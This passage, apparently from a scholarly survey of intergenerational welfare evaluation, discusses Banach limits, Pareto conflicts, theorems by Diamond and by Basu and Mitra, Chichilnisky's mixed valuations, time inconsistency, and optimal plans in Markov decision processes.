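*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* sets a stricter standard, computability. It proves that merely finitely additive probabilities are not computable on a broad class of spaces, and concludes that agents with bounded powers cannot have them. This standard would exclude too much if applied to streams. A program that reads a stream entry by entry must answer after finitely many entries, and later entries could still change the value, so it cannot compute even the limit of a convergent stream. But a planner with a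 description of the stream can often find that limit at once. The lack of a formula is therefore a better objection to Banach limits than the lack of a program.

One reply is to evaluate only the streams on which all patient valuations agree, those with a long-run average. Nakamura shows that sums and limits of such streams also have long-run averages, but other natural combinations may not. Suppose one country prospers at even dates, while another prospers at even dates during the good stretches of the doubling stream and at odd dates during the bad ones. Each prospers half the time. But the share of dates at which both prosper oscillates between about ⅙ and ⅓, so planners who agree about each country can disagree about how often both prosper.

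Planners could instead report the whole interval of values, which has a formula even though the individual valuations do not. When they compare two streams, they should report the interval for the difference. The doubling stream has values from ⅓ to ⅔, and adding 0.1 at every date gives values from 0.433 to 0.767. The two intervals overlap, even though every patient valuation gives the second stream a value exactly 0.1 higher.

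Valuing each stream at the midpoint of its interval gives up linearity. Consider nine streams, one for each possible first digit of a date, with welfare 1 at the dates that begin with that digit and 0 at all others. The streams add up to a constant 1, but the midpoints of their intervals add up to about 1.23. Another formula may handle this case, but by Pincus and Solovay's results, ZFC cannot prove that any formula works for every bounded stream.

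The remaining reply is to accept an incomplete ranking, in which x is at least as good as y only if every patient valuation agrees. This ranking is explicit, since it requires only that the lower limit of the running averages of x − y is not negative. It does not rank the digit stream against a constant ⅓. Lauwers attributes such gaps to taking an unbiased position, and they seem preferable to a verdict that depends on an ultrafilter nobody can specify.

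The gaps may also matter less for decisions than for evaluations. Neyman studies decision problems with finitely many possible situations and finitely many actions in each, where the current situation and action determine the chances of what happens next. He proves that for any valuation and any positive margin, some plan comes within that margin of the best according to all valuations close to the given one. Two valuations count as close if they give nearly the same weight to single dates. All patient valuations give single dates no weight, so one plan is nearly best according to all of them. Planners may still disagree about the value of a plan that alternates between a good action and a bad one in ever longer stretches, but they can agree on which plan to adopt.

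## Gains that count for nothing: the conflict with the Pareto principles

Whether a future counts as good can depend on which Banach limit is used, but certain gains and losses have zero value under all of them. Three changes to a constant stream of welfare 1 show how much this leaves out.

In the first case, each of the first million generations loses one unit of welfare. These generations have a combined weight of zero, so the stream is still worth 1. This violates strong Pareto, which ranks the original stream higher.

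The second change adds 1 at the dates 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so infinitely many generations gain. But square numbers make up such a small share of any long window of dates that every Banach limit gives these dates a combined weight of zero. Banach limits therefore violate even a weaker form of strong Pareto that applies only when infinitely many generations gain.

In the third case, generation t gains 1/(t + 1), so the gains are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Everyone benefits, but the gains tend to zero, and a Banach limit values a convergent stream at its limit. It therefore gives the whole stream of gains a value of zero, which violates weak Pareto. Yet the gains add up to 14.4 over the first million dates, and their sum grows without limit.

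Banach limits still satisfy uniform Pareto. If everyone gains at least 0.01, monotonicity and linearity make the gain worth at least 0.01. A gain can also count when only some generations benefit. If one generation in every thousand gains 1, at regular intervals, the gain is worth 0.001. By Sucheston's formula, a stream of gains without losses is worth nothing under every Banach limit exactly when its highest average over windows of a given length tends to zero as that length grows. It has positive value under every Banach limit exactly when its lowest such average tends to a positive limit.

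Between these two cases, Banach limits give different values, and some of those values are appalling. In the stream with rare gaps, suppose that generations outside the gaps gain 1 while generation t inside a gap gains 1/(t + 1). Everyone gains, and all but 45 of the first million generations gain a full unit, yet a Banach limit that puts all its weight on the gaps values the change at zero. Patient valuations, like all Banach limits, give the three changes above the value zero, but they give this one the value 1 because nearly everyone gains a full unit.

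### Diamond's theorem

Other impartial rankings have similar trouble. Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking of streams meets all of these conditions:

- it is complete and transitive;
- it satisfies finite anonymity;
- it satisfies strong Pareto;
- it is continuous, so that if x is at least as good as every stream in a sequence that converges uniformly to y, then x is at least as good as y, and likewise with "at most as good".

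Lauwers notes that Diamond credited the result to Yaari. A stream made of ever finer staircases shows why the conditions conflict:

x = (0; 0, ½; 0, ⅓, ⅔; 0, ¼, ½, ¾; …)

The nth staircase rises from 0 in steps of 1/n. Let y be x with welfare at date 0 raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y is better than x.

The entries of x can be rearranged using the thousandth staircase. Its top entry, 0.999, moves to date 0, each of its other entries moves up to the next step, and the 0 from date 0 goes to the bottom step. Generation 0 now has 0.999, and 999 generations each have 0.001 less than before. Only finitely many entries have moved, so the new stream is as good as x. It also differs from y by at most 0.001 at every date. Doing the same with later staircases brings the rearranged stream as close to y as one likes, so by continuity x is at least as good as y, which contradicts strong Pareto.

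Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that weak Pareto leads to the same contradiction. This is again because the staircases make a gain at any single date worthless, as long as it takes no one above 1. Gains at any finite number of dates are therefore worthless too. Suppose generation t gains 1/(t + 1), which keeps everyone's welfare at or below 1. If only the first n generations receive their gains, the stream is as good as before. The remaining gains are all smaller than 1/n, so by continuity the stream is no better when everyone gains. So under every continuous ranking that satisfies finite anonymity, there is at least one stream that the third change does not improve.

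Lauwers considers continuity the most technical of the conditions and points out that it depends on how one measures the distance between streams. The staircases support this criticism. When generation 0 gains 0.999, the 999 small losses also add up to 0.999, and gains and losses balance in the same way in every staircase. If we measured distance by adding up the differences at all dates, the rearranged streams would always be at least 1 away from y. Uniform distance is only the largest difference, so many small losses count the same as one small loss. Someone who cares about total welfare has good reason to reject this measure. Nakamura, however, regards both continuity and completeness as "normatively appealing and possibly essential" for economic applications.

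The proof does not use completeness, so even an incomplete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto violates this form of continuity.

### Basu and Mitra's theorem

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no method of giving better streams higher numbers satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if welfare can take only two levels.

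To see why, let q₀, q₁, q₂, … be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with welfare 1 at date t if qₜ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. Strong Pareto requires y(r) to have a higher number than x(r), so there is an interval between the two numbers.

If s is a real number larger than r, infinitely many rational numbers lie between them, so x(s) has infinitely many good dates that x(r) lacks. If the additional good date in y(r) is not good in x(s), swapping it with a date that is good in x(s) but not in x(r) leaves the value of y(r) unchanged. After any such swap, x(s) is at least as good as y(r) at every date and better at infinitely many, so it has a higher value. The intervals for r and s therefore do not overlap. Since each interval contains a rational number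 that no other interval contains, there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers between 0 and 1, which is false.

Dubey and colleagues adapt this proof by replacing single dates with blocks of rapidly growing length. They also report an earlier result by Juan Crespo and colleagues, which replaces strong Pareto with the principle that a gain counts if infinitely many generations benefit. Any numerical value that satisfies finite anonymity therefore fails to rise for some gain to infinitely many generations, though not necessarily for the gain at the square numbers.

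Whether a suitable value exists for weak Pareto depends on the possible levels of welfare. If they are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, the lowest level in a stream is a suitable value, because raising every entry raises the lowest one. No suitable value exists if welfare can take every level from 0 to 1. Dubey and colleagues cite the general result that a suitable value exists exactly when the possible levels do not include a list that rises endlessly in one direction and falls endlessly in the other, such as …, ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, ….

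These theorems leave a few options. Exponential discounting gives up finite anonymity and keeps everything else. Someone who keeps finite anonymity can weaken the Pareto principle, or can keep strong Pareto and give up numerical values. Complete rankings that satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist but have no explicit description. Goodman and Lederman explain that this is why economists have turned to incomplete rankings.

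### What the replies cost

The following two streams help to compare the options:

h = (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) and b = (10, 0, 0, 0, …)

Every generation has something in h, but only the first does in b. The cumulative total of b is higher until date 12,367, when the total of h passes 10. After that, h's lead grows without limit.

Nakamura accepts uniform Pareto to keep completeness and continuity. Both h and b have a long-run average of zero, so they are equally good, and no better than a stream of zeros. Nakamura describes this as "slightly weakening" the Pareto principle, but it affects every policy whose benefits eventually fade, which probably includes most policies. For example, curing a disease a century before it would have died out anyway would not count as an improvement.

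Some philosophers doubt that one should insist on Pareto in infinite cases at all, and *Infinite utility* (2021) mentions such doubts. The conflict between Pareto for people and Pareto for times may justify them in comparisons between differently arranged worlds, but it gives little reason to ignore a gain to one generation that makes nobody worse off.

**Giving up completeness.** Jonsson and Voorneveld keep strong Pareto and finite anonymity. By their criterion, *limit-discounted utilitarianism*, x is at least as good as y if

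lim inf [(x₀ − y₀) + d·(x₁ − y₁) + d²·(x₂ − y₂) + …] ≥ 0, as d → 1

The discounted total of h is −ln(1 − d)/d, and the total of b is 10. With d = 0.99, the total of h is 4.65, but it passes 10 when d reaches about 0.99995 and grows without limit as d approaches 1. The criterion therefore ranks h above b, and b above a stream of zeros.

Under a Banach limit, we can delay a stream by putting any level of welfare in front of it without changing its value. Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's *compensation principle*, the value stays the same only if the new first entry equals the stream's long-run average, where that average exists. For example, putting ½ in front of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) gives an equally good stream. Together with strong Pareto and full additivity, the principle determines how to rank any two streams whose difference eventually repeats or has a finite sum.

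Stationarity and strong Pareto together rule out the equality that made Banach limits attractive in the first place, between the alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its shift, (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Under *stationarity*, a condition due to Koopmans, two equally good streams remain equally good when we put the same first entry in front of both. Suppose the alternating stream is as good as its shift. Putting a 0 in front of both then makes (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The original stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) must therefore also be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). But the two differ only in a gain at date 0, so strong Pareto requires the original to be better.

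Some pairs of streams also remain unranked, such as the doubling stream and a constant ½. As d approaches 1, the difference between their discounted totals swings ever more widely between positive and negative.

**Breaking ties.** One can also rank streams by a patient valuation and use a second criterion only when two streams have the same value. Lauwers recommends a similar two-step procedure for rules that leave many streams equally good, and he traces it to John Ferejohn and Talbot Page. Since h and b both have value zero, their ranking depends on the second criterion. Discounting with d = 0.99 ranks b higher, while limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks h higher.

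With discounting as the second criterion, the ranking is complete and satisfies strong Pareto, but it violates finite anonymity, because it places (10, 0, 0, …) above (0, 10, 0, …). This bias matters because ties are common. Any two policies whose effects on welfare fade away have the same long-run consequences, so discounting would settle most ordinary choices. Adding a discounted value to the Banach limit, instead of using it only for ties, would extend the bias to all choices. Limit-discounted utilitarianism avoids the bias but leaves some ties unresolved.

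Basu and Mitra's theorem assumes that values are real numbers. In *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, Pivato (2011) instead compares streams by sums that can be infinitely large or infinitely small. He derives such rankings from finite anonymity, separability and a weak continuity condition, and shows that they are complete and satisfy strong Pareto. *Evaluating the Infinite* also proposes such values for utility streams.

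Pivato's sums do not depend on the order of dates, but the idea is easiest to see in an earlier version by Fleurbaey and Michel. It adds up welfare over the first N dates, where N is an infinitely large whole number. By this measure, b totals 10 and h totals about ln N + 0.58, which is infinite, so h is better. Dividing these totals by N gives infinitely small averages. The Banach limit built from N rounds both averages to zero, and this rounding causes the Pareto violations.

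Without rounding, the three changes at the start of this section also have different values. The loss to the first million generations is worth −1,000,000, the gain at the square numbers about √N, and the gain of 1/(t + 1) to everyone about ln N. The gain at the square numbers is therefore worth more than the gain to everyone.

But these values depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify. The ultrafilter determines whether N is odd or even, and the totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its shift differ by 1 if N is odd and are equal if N is even.

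### Sacrifice without limit

Even a ranking that counts every gain can require the kind of sacrifice that Arrow objected to. Suppose generation 0 loses 1,000 units of welfare so that every later generation gains 0.01. A step in one of Nakamura's proofs shows why this must be an improvement if transfers of welfare between two generations leave a stream equally good. Now transfer 0.005 from each of 200,001 later generations to generation 0. Every generation is then at least 0.005 better off than before the sacrifice, so by uniform Pareto the result is better than the original stream. Since the transfers left the stream equally good, the sacrifice was already an improvement.

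The same argument works for any finite number of generations, any loss and any uniform gain. It requires neither continuity nor completeness, and its conclusion holds under all four replies. Strong Pareto also rules out pointless sacrifice. If a million generations suffer for nobody's benefit, a Banach limit assigns no loss to their suffering, whereas limit-discounted utilitarianism does. But if every later generation gains even a tiny fixed amount, both rank the outcome as better.

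Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997), in *Sacrificing the Patrol*, explain why such impersonal rankings are attractive despite this. Future people have no power over us, and it is unclear how to represent them in an imagined agreement about fair principles. Adding up welfare avoids these problems, because "my utility, my neighbour's and that of our descendants" all have the same weight. But this removes any special protection for people alive now. An army might sacrifice a patrol to save the rest of its soldiers. Similarly, an infinite future can always outweigh a finite group, even when the people in that future are not in danger.

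Defenders of impartiality can reply that anyone who thinks keeping the 1,000 units is at least as good as sacrificing them must also think that generation 0 may take 1,000 units even if this makes everyone after it 0.01 worse off. This is a problem for critics who reject the sacrifice only because it is large, but less of one for those who object to how badly off it leaves generation 0, since losing 1,000 units matters more to people left destitute than to people who remain rich.

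One response is therefore to limit sacrifice by taking inequality into account. Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden propose that a sacrifice by the first generation for a lasting uniform gain is an improvement if that generation remains better off than the later ones. Their condition does not settle cases where the first generation ends up worse off. A rule by Stéphane Zuber and Asheim, which Lauwers describes, settles these cases without favouring early generations. It discounts by rank instead of by date, so the worst-off generation has the most weight, whenever it lives. With a rank discount factor of 0.9, the stream (0, 1.1, 1.1, …) has a value of 0.99, below that of a constant stream of 1. Under this rule, lowering generation 0 from 1 to 0 to raise every other generation from 1 to 1.1 would therefore not be an improvement.

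This shows that treating dates equally does not require unlimited sacrifice unless transfers are also treated as neutral. But Zuber and Asheim's rule does not solve the Pareto problem, because it ranks h no higher than a stream of zeros.

Concern for inequality may also create new demands. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* considers the suggestion that we may favour ourselves because later generations will probably be richer. But an aversion to inequality strong enough to cancel the demands of the far future would also require people today to give up most of their resources for tiny benefits to their worse-off contemporaries.

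Another defence is that the sacrifices available in practice are limited. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) studies a fishery in which the fish left after each catch reproduce. Suppose a remaining stock of s grows to 2s − s² by the next period. With an initial stock of 0.1, people can catch about 0.049 in every period forever. If they catch nothing for four periods, the stock grows to 0.81, and from then on they can catch 0.25 in every period, the most that any constant stock allows. Four generations give up a small catch so that all later ones can have five times as much. Waiting is also better under discounting with d = 0.99. However, a Banach limit would assign the same value if people stopped fishing for a million periods, although the stock would have recovered after four.

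Khan and Stinchcombe interpret their rankings as limits of rankings for a society that will end at some distant, uncertain date. If the last date were known and all generations had equal weight, a gain of 0.01 to each later generation would outweigh a loss of 1,000 to generation 0 only if there were more than 100,000 later generations. A gain of 0.00001 would require more than 100 million. The infinite model counts both sacrifices as improvements, regardless of how long the future is expected to last. If the model is meant to approximate a long but finite future, this result supports a sacrifice only when the gain per generation, multiplied by the number of generations we can reasonably expect, exceeds the loss.

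## Giving weight to both the present and the far future

Banach limits put no bound on what early generations may have to sacrifice, while under exponential discounting a small gain now can outweigh an enormous permanent loss that starts late enough. One compromise is to give positive weight to both parts of Yosida and Hewitt's decomposition:

V(x) = (1 − λ)·(w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + λ·φ(x)

As before, φ is purely finitely additive and the weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … add up to one. The number λ is the far future's share, and V is a *mixed valuation* if λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

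### Two axioms against dictatorship

The best-known case for mixed valuations is Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996). She complains that at a discount rate of 5%, the earth's entire output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, so preventing the earth's destruction would be worth no more than an apartment. Her figure is too low. Discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so an output of $30 trillion would have a present value of nearly $2 billion, which is still very little to pay for preventing the earth's destruction.

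Her two axioms exclude two kinds of ranking. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it places x above y, there is a date after which any changes to the two streams, within the fixed floor and ceiling on welfare, leave x above y. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the future* if, whenever it places x above y, changing any finite number of entries in either stream leaves x above y.

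Exponential discounting is a dictatorship of the present. For example, suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1, the discount factor d is 0.95, and stream x is worth 0.01 more than stream y. The dates from 104 on have a total weight of 0.0048, so changing both streams at those dates can change the difference in value by at most 0.0096, and x is still worth more. Banach limits are dictatorships of the future, because changing finitely many entries never affects the value.

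Chichilnisky also requires the ranking to be complete, have a numerical representation and satisfy strong Pareto. She calls a ranking that meets all these conditions a *sustainable preference*. Her Theorem 1 shows that such rankings exist, and Theorem 2 describes those that are continuous and *independent*, meaning that the rate at which one generation's welfare can make up for another's does not depend on how well off they are. These rankings are, apart from a choice of scale, the mixed valuations that give every date a positive weight.

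Independence makes the valuation linear, so it splits into the two parts of the formula. Strong Pareto makes every wₜ positive, and the axiom against dictatorship of the present makes λ positive. The axiom against dictatorship of the future adds nothing, because strong Pareto already implies it. If x and y differ only in that x has a higher entry at date 0, strong Pareto ranks x above y, but giving both streams the same entry at date 0 makes them identical, so the ranking depends on the present.

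Chichilnisky's two axioms are much weaker than equal treatment of the present and the future, although she presents them as a form of it. A far-future share of either 0.000001 or 0.999999 satisfies them. They also allow single dates to have very different weights. Finite anonymity would require λ = 1, so every mixed valuation violates it.

### What the far future's share does to a sacrifice

In one of Chichilnisky's examples, an economy depends on a forest. Unless people limit logging during the first N dates, the trees eventually die out and welfare is zero from then on. For every discount factor, there are cases in which destroying the forest has the highest discounted value. A mixed valuation with a large enough λ ranks saving the forest above destroying it.

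How large λ must be depends on the sacrifice. Suppose each of the first n generations gives up 1 unit of welfare so that every later generation gains g. With exponential weights in the first part of the formula, the sacrifice is worthwhile if g exceeds

(1 − λ)(1 − dⁿ) / (λ + (1 − λ)dⁿ)

For d = 0.95, the required gains are as follows.

| Far future's share λ | 100 dates of sacrifice | 1,000 dates of sacrifice |
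|---|---|---|
| 0 (discounting alone) | 168 | about 2 × 10²² |
| 0.01 | 62 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 (a Banach limit) | any positive gain | any positive gain |

The required gain never exceeds (1 − λ)/λ, however long the sacrifice lasts, so even a small weight on the far future greatly affects how very long sacrifices are valued. A mixed valuation also limits how much the present must sacrifice. In the previous section's example, a loss of 1,000 units at date 0 gives every later generation 0.01. With λ = ½ and d = 0.95, each later generation would have to gain about 25.6 to justify that loss. A mixed valuation therefore answers Arrow's objection better than a Banach limit can, although the axioms give no reason to choose λ = ½ over λ = 0.01.

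A mixed valuation gives very little weight to the generations between the near future and eternity. With the same λ and d, date 0 has a weight of 0.025, while the dates from 500 to 1,000,000 together weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹². A gain of 1 at date 0 would make up for a loss of more than six billion at every one of those dates. The far future's share of the weight counts only effects that last forever, so a mixed valuation uses discounting alone to rank policies whose effects fade away, just as a patient valuation does when discounting breaks its ties. Other choices of the weights wₜ can move the neglected period further away but cannot remove it, because weights that add up to one must become negligible after some date.

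### Which weights for the far future?

Chichilnisky's axioms allow φ to be any purely finitely additive valuation, including one based on an ultrafilter that makes the even-numbered dates decisive. The cumulative-total principle narrows the choice. Neyman proves (Theorem 3) that a linear, normalised valuation satisfies this principle exactly when it is a patient valuation, a weighted sum whose weights never increase from one date to the next, or a mixture of the two.

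The weights cannot increase over time because the principle makes a gain at one date at least as good as the same gain a date later. If λ is positive, φ must be patient, but the earlier proof for patient valuations needs a change because it offset early shortfalls by raising welfare at date 0, which may now have positive weight. The new proof takes any number c above the upper limit of the running averages of x and sets the entries of c − x before a late date n to zero. The cumulative total of c − x grows without limit, so one can choose n such that the new stream's cumulative total is never negative, and so its value is not negative either. For late n, the weighted sum contributes almost nothing to this value and the zeros do not affect φ, so φ(x) is at most c. The lower bound follows as before.

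Neyman regards valuations with a positive λ as limits of ordinary ones, or as imprecise descriptions of them. For example, half the weight could follow exponential discounting while the other half is spread evenly over the first k dates, with k growing without limit. This suggests that keeping k finite would remedy the neglect of the middle. If k is a million, the dates from 500 to 1,000,000 have about half the total weight, and their weight falls close to zero only in the limit. A planner who gives weight to the far future because she cares about the next million generations should therefore use a finite k.

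Mixed valuations also lack an explicit formula, because φ has none. Eveson and Thijssen (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Existence of Quasi-Equilibrium in Exchange Economies*, object on this ground to Chichilnisky's later use of such valuations as prices, since no algorithm would let a planner or an auctioneer construct them. They consider only convergent streams, on which φ is the limit, and add a weight on that limit to a discounted sum. Their formula is explicit, but it does not assign a value to a future that alternates forever between good and bad dates. They think the approach would extend to repeating streams.

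### Separate rankings of the near and distant future

One can also obtain a formula by giving up linearity. In *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting*, Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018) assume only Marinacci's basic axioms without the preference for smoothing. They ask when a ranking that satisfies these axioms contains one ranking of the near future and another of the distant future.

A natural test of whether the distant future matters is to add a constant gain or loss from date T on and see whether its effect vanishes as T grows. Drugeon and Ha-Huy show that this test can fail. A simple case of their counterexample is the rule

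V(x) = min{x₀, max{x₁, lim inf x}}

where lim inf x is the lower limit of the stream. Starting from a stream of zeros, a constant gain or loss that begins after date 1 makes no difference. But (3, 1, 0, 0, …) is worth 1, and raising welfare to 2 from any later date on, however late, raises the value to 2. Whether the distant future matters can thus depend on what happens at the first two dates.

Two further axioms exclude such cases. The first concerns the late entries of a stream x and those of any constant stream. One of the two must be at least as good as the other, up to an arbitrarily small margin, whatever the early entries are. The second axiom says the same about early entries, whatever the late ones are. Every stream then has a near value C(x) and a distant value D(x), and

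V(x) = (1 − χ)·C(x) + χ·D(x)

The share χ can take two values, one for streams whose distant value is higher than their near value and another for streams whose distant value is lower. Suppose χ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A stream with a near value of 1 and a distant value of 2 is worth 1.2, while one with a near value of 2 and a distant value of 1 is worth 1.4. The rule gives the distant future more weight when it is the worse part, so each stream is worth the lowest value it gets from any share between 0.2 and 0.6. Drugeon and Ha-Huy call this pattern pessimistic and the reverse optimistic. The two shares are equal under one more axiom, which concerns mixing streams with a stream that has one constant level early and another late.

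Neither C nor D has to be linear. A planner could use the discounted value as C and the lower limit of the running averages as D, which gives a complete ranking with an explicit formula. As with the other worst-case rules, she would have to accept that the value of a sum can exceed the sum of the values.

Drugeon and Ha-Huy study α-maxmin rules, which combine a stream's best and worst evaluations, and impose similar conditions about delay on the near and distant rankings. In the simplest case, the near ranking uses exponential weights and the distant one uses Banach limits, so each treats a delay consistently on its own, but their combination does not.

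### How a delay changes the verdict

A planner might give half the weight to exponential discounting with d = ½ and half to a Banach limit. Suppose a project costs 5 at once and brings 1 at every later date, so its effects are (−5, 1, 1, 1, …). Its discounted value is ½ × (−5 + 1) = −2 and its Banach limit is 1. Its overall value is therefore ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −0.5, so the planner should not start it now.

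If the project starts one date later, the discounted value is −1 and the Banach limit is still 1, so the total is 0. The total is 0.25 after a delay of two dates and ½ − 1/2ⁿ after a delay of n dates. A delay moves the discounted part toward zero and leaves the Banach limit unchanged, so waiting improves this project, whose discounted part is negative. Waiting made the earlier example of a gain now followed by a permanent loss worse because its discounted part was positive.

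At date 0, the planner prefers starting the project at date 2, worth 0.25, to never starting it, worth 0. But if she applies the same weights afresh at date 2, starting at once is again worth −0.5 and waiting two more dates is again worth 0.25. If she re-evaluates at every date, she keeps putting the project off and never starts it. Neither valuation alone causes this delay, because whatever the start date, discounting with d = ½ rejects the project and a Banach limit values it at 1.

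This example contradicts Neyman's Fact 8, which says that a valuation of Neyman's kind is stationary exactly when it is a mixture of a patient valuation and exponential discounting. Stationarity here is a form of Koopmans' condition: putting the same first entry in front of two streams never changes their order. The Banach limit in the example can be a patient valuation, since every Banach limit gives a convergent stream its limit. Yet the project is worse than a stream of zeros, and the two become equally good when a 0 is put in front of both.

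Only the pure cases are stationary. If a linear valuation is stationary, a delay multiplies the value of every stream by the same factor, as the delay principle also requires. A mixture cannot meet this condition, because a delay shrinks its discounted part but not its patient part. Mixtures are stationary only in a limited sense. If two streams have the same value under the patient part, a delay multiplies the difference between their values by d, so it cannot reverse their ranking.

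Neyman's Fact 4 correctly classifies the valuations with a closely related property. A valuation is *recursive* if the first entry of a stream and the value of the rest determine the value of the whole. By Fact 4, only patient valuations and exponential discounting are recursive. In the example, the project and a constant stream of −½ are both worth −0.5. With a 0 in front of each, the project is worth 0 and the constant stream is worth −0.375, so the valuation in the example is not recursive. Facts 4 and 8 cannot both be true, because a stationary linear valuation must also be recursive.

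### Later generations with the same criterion

This inconsistency can also arise without Banach limits. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, cite a result of Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about people who discount at different rates. Any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and gives no one complete control is inconsistent over time. A mixed valuation resembles a committee of two, in which one member discounts and the other does not. A committee whose members have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 would also be inconsistent over time.

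Markets face a further problem when people value the future differently. Eveson and Thijssen study consumers who each have their own mixed valuation, and find that some efficient allocations are unattainable unless the consumers' relative weights on very late dates match their relative weights on the limit. Suppose two consumers both give the limit half the weight, but one discounts at 0.9 and the other at 0.95. At late dates the second consumer's weight is far greater, so it is efficient to give her almost everything, but their equal weights on the limit make sharing better there. The allocation has to switch from giving her almost everything to sharing at some point, and a later switch is always better.

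A planner can avoid reversing her own decisions by keeping the weights she had at date 0 and rescaling those that remain. In the example with d = ½, the far future's share then rises from ½ at date 0 to ⅔ at date 1, ⅘ at date 2 and 0.999 at date 10. At date 2 the project is worth ⅘ × 1 + ⅕ × (−2) = 0.4, so she would no longer prefer to abandon it, although waiting one more date would raise the value to 0.6. In *Towards a Decomposition for the Future*, Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018) study rankings that change with the date in a similar way. The value from each date on is a weighted average of welfare at that date and the value from the next date on, and the weights can vary over time. In the example, the weight on the value from the next date on rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.9 and so on towards 1.

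This consistency makes date 0 special. The first generation gives half the weight to its own near future, but the generation at date 10 may give its near future only a thousandth. It is hard to see why later generations should accept weights that depend on how long ago someone drew up the plan.

Asheim and Ekeland instead let every generation use the same mixture and take into account what its successors will do. They study Ramsey's model, in which each generation divides output between consumption and additions to a stock, which can represent capital or a natural resource. Under discounting alone, a society builds up or runs down its stock toward the level at which one more unit yields a return equal to the discount rate.

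No plan is optimal for a mixed valuation in this model, so Asheim and Ekeland look for equilibria, in which no generation can do better given how later ones will behave. If the stock starts below the discounting level, the only equilibrium path is the one that is optimal under discounting alone, and the far future's share has no effect. If it starts above that level, the generations may conserve more than they would under discounting alone. Their strategies can include several levels at which the stock comes to rest. If a generation consumes more and pushes the stock below one of these levels, its successors let the stock fall to the next. The extra consumption then brings a short-term gain but a permanent loss, and the far future's share makes that loss count in the generation's valuation.

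Asheim and Ekeland find these results attractive because they support helping later generations who would be worse off than the present one, without imposing an unlimited duty to save for those who will be better off. This divides burdens more reasonably than a Banach limit does. But the division depends on what each generation expects of the next, and the model has many equilibria. To single out one outcome, they assume that every generation settles on an equilibrium that is nearly the best available to it and expects all later generations to do the same.

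## Choosing plans: endless postponement, repeated decisions and the risk of extinction

A mixed valuation can leave a planner without a best plan, as in Asheim and Ekeland's model, and so can a Banach limit alone. Suppose a society invests everything before date T, with a welfare of 0, and lives off the proceeds from date T on, with a constant welfare of T/(T + 1). If it stops investing at date 9, its welfare is 0.9 from then on, and if it stops at date 99, its welfare is 0.99 from then on.

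Each of these streams converges to T/(T + 1), so every Banach limit gives it that value. Stopping one date later is always better, so no stopping date is best. But investing forever gives a stream of zeros, which is worth 0. A planner who accepts each one-date delay as an improvement therefore ends up with a plan as bad as never investing.

Comparing cumulative totals leads to the same problem. Waiting from date T to date T + 1 loses T/(T + 1) once and then gains 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)) at every later date, so the gains make up for the loss after T(T + 2) dates. For T = 99 this takes 9,999 dates, but the future is infinite, so the catching-up criterion also ranks waiting higher.

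Under exponential discounting, there is a best plan. With d = 0.99, stopping at T is worth 0.99ᵀ · T/(T + 1), which is highest, at about 0.82, when T is 9 or 10. As T grows, the payoff at each date approaches 0, and so does the discounted value of the stream. Under a Banach limit, the values approach 1 as T grows, but the plan that never stops has value 0.

Averaging over a long but finite future also gives a best plan. The best stopping date is 999 over the first million dates and 9,999 over the first hundred million. A planner who uses a Banach limit as a stand-in for such an average can settle for a plan that is nearly best. If she stops at date 99, no other plan beats hers by more than 0.01, although the Banach limit gives her no reason to choose date 99 over date 999.

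Adding some discounting does not always help. If half the weight follows discounting with d = ½ and half a Banach limit, stopping at date T is worth

V = ½ · (1 + 1/2ᵀ) · T/(T + 1)

This is 0.375 for T = 1, 0.417 for T = 2 and 0.425 for T = 4, and it keeps rising towards ½ without reaching it. Waiting one more date multiplies the last factor by 1 + 1/(T(T + 2)) and divides the middle factor by less than 1 + 1/2ᵀ⁺¹. Since 2ᵀ⁺¹ is always at least T(T + 2), waiting another date always raises the value. But with d = 0.99, the best date is 14, and the plan is worth 0.87. Discounting at ½ gives almost no weight to anything after the first few dates, so further delay soon carries almost no penalty.

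Treating generations equally does not always lead to endless postponement. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans studied a model of economic growth under positive, zero and negative discount rates, and found that zero is the lowest rate for which an optimal path exists. In that model, capital beyond a certain level no longer raises lasting consumption, so waiting eventually brings no further gain. In the example above, each additional period of investment raises welfare permanently.

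### Decisions with finitely many situations

The postponement example needs infinitely many possible levels of investment. Neyman studies *finite Markov decision processes*, which have only finitely many situations and actions, and fixed rules that link actions to welfare and to the next situation. A plan specifies what to do at each date, which may depend on what has happened so far or on a coin toss. Each plan produces a stream of expected welfare, and a valuation can rank these streams.

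Even here, a mixed valuation may have no best plan. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two situations. In the first, the planner can stay and receive 1, or receive 0 and switch to the second, which pays 1.5 at every date from then on. Half the valuation's weight follows discounting with d = ½, and the other half is purely finitely additive.

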